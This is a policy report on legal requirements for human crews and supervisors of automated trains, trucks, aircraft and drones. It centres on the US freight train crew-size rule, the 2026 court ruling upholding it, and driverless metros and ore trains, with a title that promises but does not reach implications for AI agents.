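# Human-presence rules for automated trains, trucks, aircraft and drones, and what they imply for AI agents

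## What a human-presence rule is

In the United States, a large freight train generally needs two people on board, while a self-driving truck can run in some states with nobody in the cab. An airliner needs two pilots, even though its autopilot flies most of the route. Proposed federal drone rules would let one person on the ground oversee many aircraft at once.

A human-presence rule is a legal requirement that a person be on board, in remote control, or available to approve or intervene while an automated system works. These rules differ in how much the person must still do when the machine can largely run itself. Transport regulators have written such rules for decades. Governments now face a similar choice over AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks without instruction at each step.

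### Five questions that describe a rule

Two rules that both require a human can still differ in where the person must be, how many people there must be, what licence they must hold, what they must be able to do, and how many machines each of them may oversee.

Human-presence rules vary in how precisely they specify where the person must be. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) allows the second crewmember on a US freight train to ride outside the locomotive cab, provided that this person can talk directly with the engineer and stays on the train except for short tasks on the ground. On the most automated metros, the nearest responsible employee may sit in a control centre miles away.

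The number of people required often depends on the kind of service as well as the equipment. *Composition of flight crew*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires US airlines to use at least two pilots. A separate section with the same title requires smaller commercial operators, such as charter companies, to use a second pilot once the aircraft has ten or more passenger seats. The Code's general flying rules allow an aircraft certificated for one pilot to fly with one.

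Pilots, locomotive engineers, train conductors and truck drivers all need a certificate or licence for their own kind of work. Each human-presence rule must also specify whether someone who only watches or advises an automated machine needs the same licence as someone who drives it.

The person may need skills unrelated to steering or braking. In autumn 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, inspected two Texas rail yards and found several cases in which Mexican crews had trouble understanding English. In July 2026 the government proposed stricter language and certification standards for these crews, mainly so that they can talk with dispatchers and emergency responders in a crisis, as Funk (2026) reported in *Trump administration pushes tougher English rules for Mexican train crews*. The government has also pressed truck drivers on English because they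 have to read road signs and speak with first responders after an accident.

The person's power over the machine also varies. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard vocabulary for automated road vehicles, distinguishes a remote driver from a remote assistant. The remote driver brakes and steers in real time. The remote assistant gives information or advice when the vehicle meets a situation that its automated system cannot manage. In one of the standard's examples, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane. The assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed, but the automated system does all the driving.

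This difference affects the supervision ratio, the number of machines one person oversees at a time. A remote driver must attend to one vehicle continuously, while a remote assistant works only when a request comes in and so can serve several vehicles. The safe number depends on how often requests arrive, how long each takes, and what a vehicle does while it waits.

### Levels for road vehicles

SAE International, an engineering association that writes technical standards, sorts driving automation into six levels according to who performs the driving task. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or route.

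| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief interventions at most | Drives | Conventional cruise control, which holds a set speed whatever the traffic does |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises | A motorway feature that keeps both lane and gap |
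| 3 | Performs the whole driving task under stated conditions | Takes over on request | A feature for traffic jams on freeways |
| 4 | Performs the whole task and handles its own failures under stated conditions | Nothing, while those conditions hold | A ride-hailing car confined to one mapped area |
| 5 | Does the same without such limits | Nothing | A car that its owner sends to the airport to fetch relatives |

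An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, so the term covers only levels 3 to 5. Newly Possible's plain-language guide, *Driving Automation Definitions*, explains that the levels describe features rather than whole vehicles, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. A car with a level 4 parking feature can still need an ordinary driver to get to the car park. The levels also describe the role the designers intended for the person, so someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver and is being negligent.

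The "stated conditions" make up the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds, hours and other circumstances in which the system is designed to work. SAE International gives the example of an automated truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day only and on specified roads. That truck could be level 4 and still be unable to drive itself at night or one street off its route, so a machine's level is little guide to what it can do unless its domain is also given.

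Levels 3 and 4 differ in how they handle failures. At level 3, the system alerts the person, keeps driving for at least several seconds, and relies on that person to take over. Some level 3 systems can pull onto a clear shoulder by themselves, but not every time they need to. At level 4, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, meaning a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot continue. A level 4 car with a fault might turn on its hazard lights, park at the roadside and call for help. A level 4 truck operating within its domain is designed not to depend on a person in the cab, so anyone there is present for legal or business reasons or as an extra precaution.

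### Grades for trains

Urban railways use a different scale, the grades of automation (GoA), which run from 0 to 4. Each grade divides a list of jobs, such as keeping trains apart and closing the doors, between staff and technical systems. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reproduces the list in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024).

| Grade | Who does what | Example |
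|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | The driver does everything by sight | A conventional tram |
| GoA 1 | The driver drives; signalling keeps routes safe and trains apart | London Underground as first built |
| GoA 2 | The system enforces a safe speed and commonly drives between stations; a driver in the cab watches the track | London's Victoria line |
| GoA 3 | The system drives and guards against collisions; staff on board handle emergencies and sometimes the doors | London's Docklands Light Railway |
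| GoA 4 | The system does all of this, with help from a control centre in emergencies | Metro lines in Singapore and Hong Kong |

The tram and the two Asian metros are examples from Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Future issues and challenges*, a French engineering reference.

A grade 4 train can by definition run with no staff on board, but the operator decides whether it does. Researchers writing for the Community of Metros, a group where urban railways compare their performance, found that some metros with grade 4 lines still put attendants on every train for reasons other than operating it.

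The same number means different things on the two scales. SAE level 3 requires a person who can take over the driving within seconds, while a grade 3 train has no driver in the cab and its attendant may mostly look after doors and passengers. The international standard that defines the rail grades covers urban passenger systems, not freight trains that cross public roads on long rural lines.

An airliner's autopilot fits neither scale. It can hold height, heading and speed, follow a programmed route and, at suitably equipped airports, land. The pilots still talk to air traffic control, judge the weather, taxi the aircraft and deal with failures. The autopilot's functions would rank at different levels under SAE's criteria. Conventional cruise control is level 0 because it does not respond to outside events, and neither does an autopilot that only holds height and heading. An automatic landing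 looks far more advanced. A more basic problem is the minimal risk condition, which for a road vehicle means stopping. Trains can also stop in most emergencies, but an airliner in flight cannot and must reach a runway.

### Allowed unless forbidden, or forbidden until approved

Neither scale is a law. SAE International's levels are descriptive and impose no requirements. Whether a machine may run without a person depends first on what the law allows by default.

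Under permitted-by-default law, a firm may use a new system unless some rule forbids it. US law on road vehicles comes close to this. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency has to approve a model before sale. Where state law does not require a driver either, a driverless truck can be legal even though no one decided to license it.

Under approval-first law, a firm must wait for a regulator's consent. In aviation, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design before it enters service, and an airline may not fly with fewer crew than the approved documents for that type specify. A manufacturer that builds an airliner one pilot can fly would still need approval for the aircraft, and the separate rule requiring airlines to use two pilots would still apply.

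Until 2024, no federal regulation set a minimum train crew in the US, as the Eleventh Circuit recounted in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The 2024 Crew Size Rule made two people the default. Certain smaller railroads may still start one-person trains once they have notified the regulator in writing, without waiting for a reply.

The starting point matters most when evidence is thin, because it determines who has to supply the proof. In 2019 the FRA dropped an earlier crew-size proposal, saying its accident data did not establish that one-person trains were less safe. Under the 2024 rule, a large railroad that wants a one-person crew must convince the FRA that the operation would be at least as safe as with two, so inconclusive data now count against the railroad.

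### Waivers and the test of equal safety

Regulators can also grant a particular applicant a waiver or exemption, which is permission to depart from a rule, usually on conditions and for a limited time. This differs from an exception in the text of the rule, which covers everyone who fits the description. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) publishes the files on waiver requests and encourages the public to take part, according to its *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024).

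Waivers can change how much human work a rule requires without changing the rule. CSX, one of the largest US freight railroads, planned to reduce human track inspections after a government waiver, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026). The outlet opposed the plan, arguing that automated inspection improves safety when it supplements human inspectors, but that the industry was using automated inspection to cut jobs.

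Regulators usually judge such requests by whether they offer an equivalent level of safety, meaning that the new way of operating must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. They word the test differently. Britain's Office of Rail and Road expects automated functions to be "at least as good as" people. The FRA first proposed to approve one-person crews that were "consistent with railroad safety", then changed the test to "as safe or safer" than a two-person crew. The Eleventh Circuit noted the FRA's explanation that the new wording gave a clearer baseline.

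Whoever applies the test has to list each job the person does now and show what will do it instead. The less obvious jobs are harder to list. The Office of Rail and Road points out that a driver also notices track defects and severe weather, and that staff on a train respond to passengers' behaviour, though nobody may have written these down as reasons for having staff there. A US railroad that asks for a one-person crew must describe the technology that will take over the second person's tasks and submit a risk assessment and up to five years of accident data.

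The test compares a new operation with current practice in the same sector and sets no common limit on risk across sectors. Airliners are already very safe, so a new way of operating them has to be very safe too. A driverless truck that matched human truck drivers would pass the same kind of test with a much higher rate of fatal accidents than an airliner.

### Who regulates what in the United States

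The federal agencies that write these rules all belong to the US Department of Transportation. The FRA regulates railroads. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates trucking companies and their drivers, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the design and safety of the trucks themselves. States issue driving licences and write most traffic law, so the law on driverless trucks can change at a state border. The FAA regulates aircraft, pilots, airlines and drones. State safety agencies are responsible for most urban metros, and the department's Federal Transit Administration oversees those agencies.

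Agencies in the same department write separate rules because each works under its own statutes, but the department sometimes considers how a rule in one sector affects another. Some commenters on the crew rule warned that its cost would push freight from trains onto trucks, which they thought could be less safe. The Federal Railroad Administration replied in *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)* that the cost would be lower than the commenters estimated and that neither the agency nor the department expected such a shift. A related concern is regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm arranges an activity to fall under a lighter rule without much changing its substance or risk.

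### "The same capability" and "similar risk"

Comparisons between sectors often rest on the claim that two machines have the same capability. This can mean that both do the ordinary work without help or, more strictly, that both can also reach a safe state by themselves after a failure, across an equally wide range of conditions. An airliner's autopilot and a level 4 truck can each control a vehicle for hours, but only the truck can reach a safe state by itself after a failure, and only in the conditions it was designed for. Another option is to compare accident records regardless of design, though a new system's record may be too short.

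A claim of "similar risk" is meaningful only if it specifies a unit. The Federal Railroad Administration counted 1.34 accidents caused by human factors per million train-miles in 2022. A truck fleet with the same rate per million truck-miles would have more accidents per ton of freight, because a single train, which can be nearly three miles long, carries far more than a truck. An average also doesn't show how the harm is spread. Many small crashes and one rare disaster can kill the same number of people over a decade, but regulators may treat them differently. It also matters whether the people at risk are crew, passengers or residents beside the line.

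No two sectors match exactly, so anyone comparing them has to state which conditions are held equal and which vary. A train cannot steer around an obstacle, but much of its track has controlled access. A truck can steer and can usually stop on the shoulder, but it shares the road with drivers who may act unpredictably. An airliner has few obstacles around it and is guided by trained controllers, but it cannot pause in flight. A small delivery drone carries nobody, so the danger is to people below and to other aircraft.

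## Freight trains in the United States

On a two-person US freight crew, the locomotive engineer drives the train. The conductor does most of the other work, which includes leading the crew, managing the train's cars, talking with dispatchers and others outside the cab, and handling problems such as mechanical breakdowns. Railroads that want one-person crews generally propose to take the conductor out of the cab, so the argument over crew size is mostly about work other than driving.

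Freight train crews averaged about five people in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that ruled on crew size in August 2026, attributed the decline to new technology. The largest railroads still have at least two people on every main-line train. Some smaller railroads run trains with one-person crews, and more have started doing so in recent years.

### What the equipment does and does not do

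An alerter is a device in the cab that checks whether the engineer is still active. If the engineer doesn't change the controls for a set time, the alerter gives a series of audible and visual warnings. If the engineer still doesn't respond, the alerter brakes the train to a stop. Below 20 mph, the warning cycle lasts about two minutes, during which a train moving at 15 mph travels half a mile.

Positive train control (PTC) guards against some mistakes by an engineer who is awake. It is meant to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into track work zones, and movement through a switch in the wrong position. It does not drive the train, and its nearest equivalent on the urban rail scale would be grade 1. A US freight train with PTC is therefore much less automated than a level 4 truck, which explains part of the contrast between the two sectors, apart from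 any difference in their rules.

The FRA identified eight safety functions of a conductor that PTC does not perform. It also noted that PTC systems have outages and malfunctions, and that railroads had only recently finished installing them.

A second crew member can matter when parking a train, even if driving it is easy. Federal rules forbid a crew to rely on air brakes to hold an unattended train. The crew must set hand brakes on the cars, then confirm that these hold with the air brakes released. The FRA argued that a lone engineer cannot do this without breaking its rules, because setting the hand brakes means leaving the cab while only the air brakes hold the train.

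### Lac-Mégantic and Casselton

In July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew rolled away and derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had parked it on a slope for the night without setting enough hand brakes. Tank cars exploded and burned, destroying much of the town centre, killing 47 people and forcing 2,000 to evacuate.

In December of that year, a crude-oil train hit a derailed grain train near Casselton, North Dakota. One train had a crew of two and the other a crew of three. The FRA credited crew members with "heroic actions" that kept the fire from growing out of control.

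Neither accident clearly shows how crew size affects safety. Canadian investigators could not conclude that having only one person aboard contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster. A second person might have set more brakes, or might have made the same mistake. The larger crews at Casselton did not prevent the collision, but they helped afterwards.

### The first attempt at a rule, 2013 to 2021

A month after Lac-Mégantic, the FRA asked its Railroad Safety Advisory Committee to review whether crew size affects safety. The committee's working group reached its deadline in April 2014 without agreeing on any recommendation.

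In March 2016 the FRA proposed a minimum crew of two, with exceptions for operations it thought posed little risk. It admitted that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe than larger ones. That year the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that the FRA start recording how many people were in the controlling cab during each accident and use the data to assess crew rules.

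In May 2019 the FRA withdrew the proposal, citing the same lack of data. It now called the link between the 2013 accidents and crew size "tangential at best". It said that the Lac-Mégantic engineer had failed to follow the rules, and that a lone employee with a well-planned emergency procedure could have managed the response at Casselton. The FRA thought one-person crews might have contributed to the industry's improving safety record. It also feared that a two-person rule would slow automation, which it expected to reduce human error.

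The FRA also declared that its withdrawal overrode any state law setting a minimum crew size. SMART-TD, a union that represents train crews at all the largest US railroads, challenged the withdrawal. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated it, cancelling its legal effect. The judges in *SMART-TD v. FRA* reasoned that blocking state minimums without setting a federal one amounted to authorising one-person crews nationwide. The FRA had never proposed that, had no data to support it, and had failed to answer the safety concerns that most commenters raised.

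### What the 2024 rule requires

The FRA proposed a new rule in July 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour. The commenters chose to write in, and many were railroad workers, so this figure doesn't measure public or expert opinion. The FRA published the final Crew Size Rule in April 2024, and it took effect on 10 June.

Exceptions to the two-person default depend on the railroad's size and on whether the train carries hazardous materials in the types and quantities that federal regulators consider most dangerous. Class I railroads are the largest freight companies, such as Union Pacific and BNSF. Class II railroads are mid-sized regional companies, and Class III railroads are about 600 short lines.

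| Railroad | One-person operation | What the railroad must do |
|---|---|---|
| Class II or III | Established at least two years before 10 June 2024 | Notify the FRA; it may then continue |
| Class II or III | New, without the listed hazardous materials | Notify the FRA before starting |
| Class II or III | Starting to carry the listed hazardous materials | Obtain special approval |
| Class I | Any | Obtain special approval |

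The two-year condition applies separately to hazardous cargo. A short line that has run one-person trains for a decade still needs approval to carry the listed materials that way if it had not already done so for two years. The 2022 proposal would have banned one-person crews from carrying these materials, but the FRA dropped the ban after short lines and others objected.

Even a railroad that only has to notify the FRA must fit the leading locomotive with a working alerter, which the crew member tests before departure. Previously, the FRA required alerters only on locomotives that run faster than 25 mph. The railroad must also keep in regular contact with the lone crew member, which matters because some short-line trains have no working radio. And it must have procedures, at least as safe as having a second person, for accidents, leaks of hazardous material and requests from emergency responders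 to move a stopped train off a road crossing.

Special approval takes longer:

1. The railroad files a petition that covers 15 topics, including the location, the class of track, the top speed, the greatest length and weight of the trains, and the hours the lone crew member will work.
2. It attaches a risk assessment. This lists the hazards of removing the second person, rates the risk from each, rates it again with the planned precautions in place, and gives evidence that the result passes the "as safe or safer" test.
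3. The FRA publishes the petition and takes public comments for 60 days.
4. It normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition. It must approve an operation that passes the test, but it can attach conditions.
5. An approved railroad reports each year on how its one-person trains have performed.

The large railroads told the Eleventh Circuit that the test was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". The judges in the majority replied that the railroads had offered nothing to support this. But a Class I railroad cannot run one-person main-line trains until it has approval, so it cannot build its own accident record to support a petition. It has to rely on evidence from railways abroad or from short lines, whose operations are generally simpler, or on analysis of the tasks involved. At the hearing, the FRA acknowledged that it expected two-person crews to remain the general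 rule.

The two-person requirement does not apply to some operations, including certain tourist and passenger trains, some loading and unloading at industrial plants, and trains run by a remote-control operator, who controls the locomotive by radio instead of from its cab.

### The evidence behind the rule

The FRA had no accident statistics comparing crew sizes, so it relied on research into how crews work, accounts from people who had worked on trains, and general industry trends.

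The research consisted of five reports that the FRA had sponsored and one from the Transportation Research Board, a body that reviews transport research. One finding was that engineers and conductors operate as a "joint cognitive system", meaning roughly that they share the work of noticing and deciding. The reports also covered fatigue and the extra mental work that new train-control technology can bring. The FRA concluded that an engineer working alone has no second person to catch errors. As the FRA itself had pointed out in 2019, none of the reports showed that one-person trains have more accidents.

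Commenters described what a second person had done in emergencies. A former engineer recalled a young child on the track who did not react to the horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive so that the child would see the warning, and the engineer believed this saved the child's life. Another commenter said a second crew member had shortened the delay when a stopped train blocked an ambulance at a crossing. A firefighters' union feared that a lone engineer might be unable to tell responders what the train was carrying or to separate the cars. These accounts show that a second person can help, but not how often, or whether a well-equipped lone engineer with help on the ground would have done worse.

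The FRA's accident figures are not evidence that one person runs a train less safely than two. In the notice that amended the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency reported that the rate of accidents caused by human factors rose by 41% between 2013 and 2022. Over the same period, the share of train accidents caused solely by human factors rose from 38.5% to 45.6%. But most trains had at least two people aboard throughout those years, so most of the increase presumably happened on trains that already met the new standard. The trend may still be a reason for caution about any large change in how railroads operate.

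A narrower set of figures covers main-track accidents that result from how crews handle trains or how railroads assemble them. Human causes accounted for 28 of these accidents in 2013 and for between 36 and 77 a year from 2018 to 2022. These figures fit better with the FRA's concern that longer trains are more complex to operate. But the rate per million train-miles, which had risen from 0.04 in 2013 to 0.13, was down to 0.07 in 2022.

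The FRA acknowledged that it did not have enough data to put a money value on the rule's benefits. The most specific benefit it named was preventing an accident in which a lone engineer collapses and the train keeps going. It counted this as a benefit "even if the type of accident foreseen has not yet occurred". An alerter would also stop that train, which is why the rule requires one on small railroads' one-person trains. This example therefore supports alerters at least as well as it supports a second person. The stronger case for a conductor rests on hand brakes, blocked crossings and the first minutes after a derailment, which no device in the cab deals with.

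### The 2026 court ruling

Six railroads and two trade associations asked the courts to strike down the rule, and a random draw sent their combined cases to the Eleventh Circuit. On 11 August 2026 a panel upheld the rule by two votes to one. Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote the majority opinion and Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented.

The large railroads' main argument was that the FRA has the legal power to regulate only when it has evidence that a rule is essential to safety. They based this on the phrase "as necessary" in the law that lets the Secretary of Transportation issue rail safety rules, a power the Secretary has passed to the FRA. Rosenbaum read the phrase as leaving the agency to decide when to act. In her view, a rule needs only a reasonable connection to the law's purpose, which is to promote rail safety.

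She also rejected the idea that the FRA needed statistics. Major rail accidents are rare but can be catastrophic, so requiring statistical certainty would force the agency to wait until enough one-person trains had crashed. She quoted a 2009 opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge and now a Supreme Court justice: "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee." She counted the first-hand accounts as evidence, though the railroads dismissed them as anecdotes. The railroads had no evidence that a second person made trains less safe or had no effect on safety.

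The railroads also hurt their case by not arguing in their opening brief that the FRA had used its judgement unreasonably. They made the argument in a later brief, but the majority considered that too late, and Rosenbaum rejected the argument anyway.

Branch accepted that judges should defer to agencies, but she objected that the FRA had reversed its 2019 conclusion on largely the same evidence. It had found the same six research reports inadequate in 2019. It supported its claim that trains were getting longer with a study published in May 2019, the month of the withdrawal, which used data from 2008 to 2017. Its concern about new technology came from one of the six reports, which dated from 2009. The figures on human-factor accidents extended past 2019, but Branch found that the FRA had not connected them with crew size.

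This matters legally because an agency that changes its policy must give good reasons, and more detailed ones if its new factual findings contradict its old ones. The majority held that the policy had not changed, since the Ninth Circuit had vacated the 2019 decision. Branch replied that vacating a decision does not erase its findings, and that the FRA itself had described the new rule as a change of position. The majority also held that, even if the policy had changed, the FRA had explained itself well enough, because it was reasonable to re-examine the research after a court had criticised how the agency treated it in 2019.

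Branch is right that little of the evidence was new. The FRA had changed how much weight it gave that evidence, and the two opinions differ on whether an agency may do that without new facts. Neither opinion cites statistics showing that one-person crews are more dangerous. The majority decided only that the FRA had acted reasonably, under a standard it called "exceedingly deferential".

### The missing labour costs

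Branch's second objection was that the FRA had left the second crew member's pay out of its cost estimate, which was $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for alerters, paperwork and risk assessments. The FRA's reason was that the large railroads already use two people and could avoid the expense in future by winning approval for one-person crews. Branch called this absurd, because a railroad has to keep paying the second person while it waits for a decision, and indefinitely if the FRA refuses.

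The cost estimate for the 2016 proposal included labour and was as high as $27.7 million. The railroads said the new estimate was lower mostly because it left labour out. The majority found that the earlier analysis had put net labour costs at only $2.01 million over the ten years, too little to explain a $21 million drop.

That answers the railroads' arithmetic but not Branch's broader point. Spread over ten years, $2.01 million would pay for only a few employees, so the 2016 analysis seems to have assumed that hardly any trains would otherwise have lost their second crew member. If that is true, the rule costs little but also prevents few crew cuts. If the large railroads would otherwise have widely adopted one-person crews, both the wages and any safety benefit are much greater. The FRA's 2024 analysis counted preventing unsafe one-person trains as a benefit but left out the wages of the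 crew members who would stay on board.

The majority also rejected several smaller challenges. The railroads argued that a 2008 law requiring them to run their own risk-reduction programmes prevented the FRA from imposing a crew rule, and that the agency had missed a 12-month deadline for finishing the rule. The short lines objected to the alerter requirement for slow trains and to the two-year cut-off for hazardous cargo. The majority held that agencies have wide discretion in setting such cut-offs.

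The usual deadline for asking the Supreme Court to hear the case was 9 November 2026, but a justice can extend it, and a request for rehearing in the lower court resets it.

### State laws and the bill in Congress

An agency can repeal its own rule if it explains why, and the deference that protected the FRA in 2026 might also protect a later decision to go back to one-person crews. SMART-TD has long wanted Congress to put the requirement in a statute rather than a "reversible rule or regulation", as it writes in *New Railroad Safety Enhancement Act builds momentum*.

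Some states have passed their own crew laws. In April 2026, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 548* (2026) prohibited railroads from moving freight with fewer than two qualified people. The FRA expects its rule to override state crew laws because it wants one national standard. If the FRA is right, a law like Virginia's would matter mainly in the absence of the federal rule.

In Congress, the two-person requirement is part of the Railway Safety Act, a response to the February 2023 derailment of a Norfolk Southern train in East Palestine, Ohio. On 21 May 2026 a House committee added the act to the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport funding bill that also covers trucking. The amendment passed by 54 votes to 11, according to a statement from Congressman Chris Deluzio's office (*Deluzio Statement on Advancing His 'Railway Safety Act' Through Must-Pass Transportation Bill*). Deluzio,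 a Democrat whose Pennsylvania district was affected by the derailment, had worked on the amendment with Troy Nehls, a Texas Republican. The committee then approved the whole bill by 62 votes to 2 (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2026).

The IAM Union, which also represents rail workers, described the provision as requiring two-person crews on most Class I freight trains, including those with hazardous cargo. PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation, specified in its summary that the crew must be one qualified conductor and one qualified engineer. The FRA's rule requires an engineer and one other crew member, typically a conductor.

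A Senate Commerce Committee summary of a rail safety bill cited the East Palestine derailment to argue for a second crew member. After the derailment, the conductor inspected the train, found the fire, set hand brakes to keep the remaining cars from rolling, and alerted first responders. As at Casselton, having more than one person aboard did not prevent the accident, so the argument is based on what the crew did after the train stopped.

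The Association of American Railroads, which represents the large companies, said the act would raise costs without proven safety benefits (Progressive Railroading, *House T&I committee approves BUILD America 250 Act*, 2026). The short lines' association also opposed it. The act is not aimed directly at short lines, but the association expected "costly and inflexible mandates" for the rail network as a whole.

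The bill has not advanced since. Existing transport programmes were due to expire at the end of September, and Congress extended them only to 11 December 2026, according to *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026), a bulletin from APTA, the public transport industry's trade association. In November, Davis (2026) noted in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House had never debated or voted on the bill, and thought it unlikely to do so in the few working days left. On 2 December, transport groups were still pressing Congress about another extension and an "eventual reauthorization", Wood (2026) reported in *Division J Coalition Urges Congress to Restore Guaranteed Transportation Funding*.

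If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control the House. Rick Larsen, who is expected to chair the transportation committee, wants to start from the existing text. Davis, whose group Transportation for America campaigns for a different approach to transport spending, wants the committee to write a new one.

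## Trains that run with nobody on board

Some railways have run trains with nobody on board for decades. They are a useful comparison for US freight because the type of machine is roughly the same, so any difference in crew rules must come from something else, such as the surroundings, the cargo, the law or labour agreements.

### How an unattended metro works

On an unattended metro, each train reports its position to a control system. The system calculates how far the train can go before reaching the train ahead or a switch that is not yet set. An onboard computer keeps the train slow enough to stop within that distance. If the train loses contact with the system, it brakes to a stop.

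A driver would also watch for people on the track. Some metros use platform doors instead, which open only when a train has stopped behind them. Others leave the platform edge open and use sensors that stop approaching trains if someone falls onto the track. Between stations, the line usually runs in a tunnel, on a viaduct or behind fences, and no roads cross it.

Staff in a control centre watch through cameras, speak to passengers over intercoms and decide what to do after a fault. Roving staff go to broken-down trains, drive them by hand if necessary, and lead passengers out. The metro still needs these workers, but each can cover several trains.

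Vancouver's SkyTrain opened in December 1985 and now has three lines totalling about 80 km. It uses track sensors instead of platform doors. Most deaths on the system have been of people who got onto the track, many of them suicides, as is also usual on metros with drivers. In July 2014, two faults within a week halted much of the network for hours, and some passengers forced the doors open and walked along the elevated track. The control system had stopped the trains safely, but too few staff were close enough to deal with the stranded passengers. The FRA has a similar worry about freight trains with a lone engineer.

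Paris converted Line 1, which opened in 1900 and has 25 stations, to driverless operation. The operator fitted platform doors, then introduced driverless trains between November 2011 and December 2012, running them among trains that still had drivers. The doors keep people off the track, so any safety gain on Line 1 comes partly from them as well as from automatic driving.

Honolulu's Skyline, the first full-scale driverless metro in the United States, opened in June 2023. An extension in October 2025 brought it to about 16 miles and 13 stations, all with platform gates. Its record is too short to support firm conclusions about rare accidents. Skyline shows that US law does not require a person on every train. The Crew Size Rule does not apply to it because the FRA has no authority over urban metros that are separate from the national rail network.

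### Ore trains in Western Australia

The closest match to a heavy freight train without a crew is AutoHaul, which the mining company Rio Tinto runs in the Pilbara, a sparsely populated region of Western Australia. Its trains are 2.4 km long and carry iron ore from 16 mines to two ports. Staff in Perth, 1,500 km away, set the routes. Computers on the train and in the operations centre then take over, and the trains pass through 42 public level crossings, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. The equipment includes radio base stations, location tracking, safety systems at the crossings and software that connects the automatic controls to the locomotives, as RailAdvent reported when Rio Tinto extended the system to a new mine.

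Ore trains in the Pilbara already ran with a single driver, so AutoHaul removed the only person on board. US railroads generally do not propose to go that far, but the Pilbara driver's job was simpler because it did not include a conductor's work of sorting cars for many customers.

Rio Tinto began running trains in autonomous mode in early 2017, with a driver on board to watch and to intervene in an emergency. The first run with nobody aboard, in October 2017, covered nearly 100 km. Kruidhof (2018) reported in *Rio Tinto gains accreditation for autonomous train operations* that by the end of March 2018, the trains were doing about 65% of their distance in autonomous mode and had covered more than 3 million km that way. A driver was aboard for almost all of that distance. iTnews' *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval* noted that the company had reported only one fully driverless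 run.

Australia's Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) approved Rio Tinto's driverless operation in May 2018. Rio Tinto then extended driverless running across its 1,700 km network in stages. Australian law requires a railway operator to show the regulator that it can manage the risks of its operations, but does not set a minimum crew.

A large US railroad could gather evidence in much the same way, by running automated trains with the usual two people aboard. This would show how well the equipment drives but reveal less about the conductor's other work, which the conductor would still be doing.

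### Accidents since the launch

AutoHaul trains have derailed several times. Other Pilbara trains, which have drivers, have had serious accidents too.

| Date | Train | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | BHP, with a driver | A train with 268 wagons ran away, and BHP deliberately derailed it |
| September 2022 | AutoHaul | 20 wagons at the rear derailed |
| June 2023 | AutoHaul | Up to 30 wagons derailed |
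| February 2024 | AutoHaul | About 38 wagons of an empty train derailed |
| March 2024 | BHP, with a driver | A train hit the back of another at low speed in a yard |
| May 2024 | AutoHaul | A recovery train hit a broken-down ore train, and 22 wagons derailed |

MQ World reported that Rio Tinto's 2023 and 2024 derailments injured nobody. The AutoHaul entries show only that such accidents happen. A broken rail or faulty wagon can derail a train with or without a driver, though a driver might notice the problem earlier. A fair comparison would need the causes of the derailments and the distance each company's trains covered.

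The collision most relevant to automation happened on 13 May 2024, when a train that Rio Tinto had sent to retrieve a loaded train stopped by a mechanical failure ran into it. ONRSR said its first enquiries would focus on how the signalling systems worked and whether people had followed them, according to Mining Magazine's *Autonomous train derailment under investigation*. Trains reported in *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* that the company suspended its "on-site override" procedure during the investigation but was confident that AutoHaul and its signalling were safe. The procedure's name suggests that staff at the scene could bypass some normal controls. If so, the weak point may have been the handover between the automatic system and people during a recovery, rather than ordinary driving.

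The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates accidents and publishes detailed findings, did not investigate the case, although ONRSR continued its own inquiry (Mining Monthly, *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*). The bureau did investigate the BHP collision two months earlier. That driver had moved forward shortly after 4:30 am, intending to stop behind a train 325 metres ahead. The ATSB found that the driver had been under stress and waking often during rest periods (*Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision*, 2024). Automatic driving removes that kind of error. The 2018 runaway also began with a job outside the cab, after the driver climbed down to deal with a stopped train. The FRA makes a similar point about a lone engineer who has to leave the cab to set hand brakes.

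### New York's second crew member

Most New York subway trains carry an operator, who drives, and a conductor, who mainly handles the doors. Some shorter trains have only an operator. On the L and 7 lines, modern signals let computers drive between stations while the operator watches from the cab. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, could therefore use fewer people on many trains, but its agreement with Local 100 of the Transport Workers Union limits its ability to do so.

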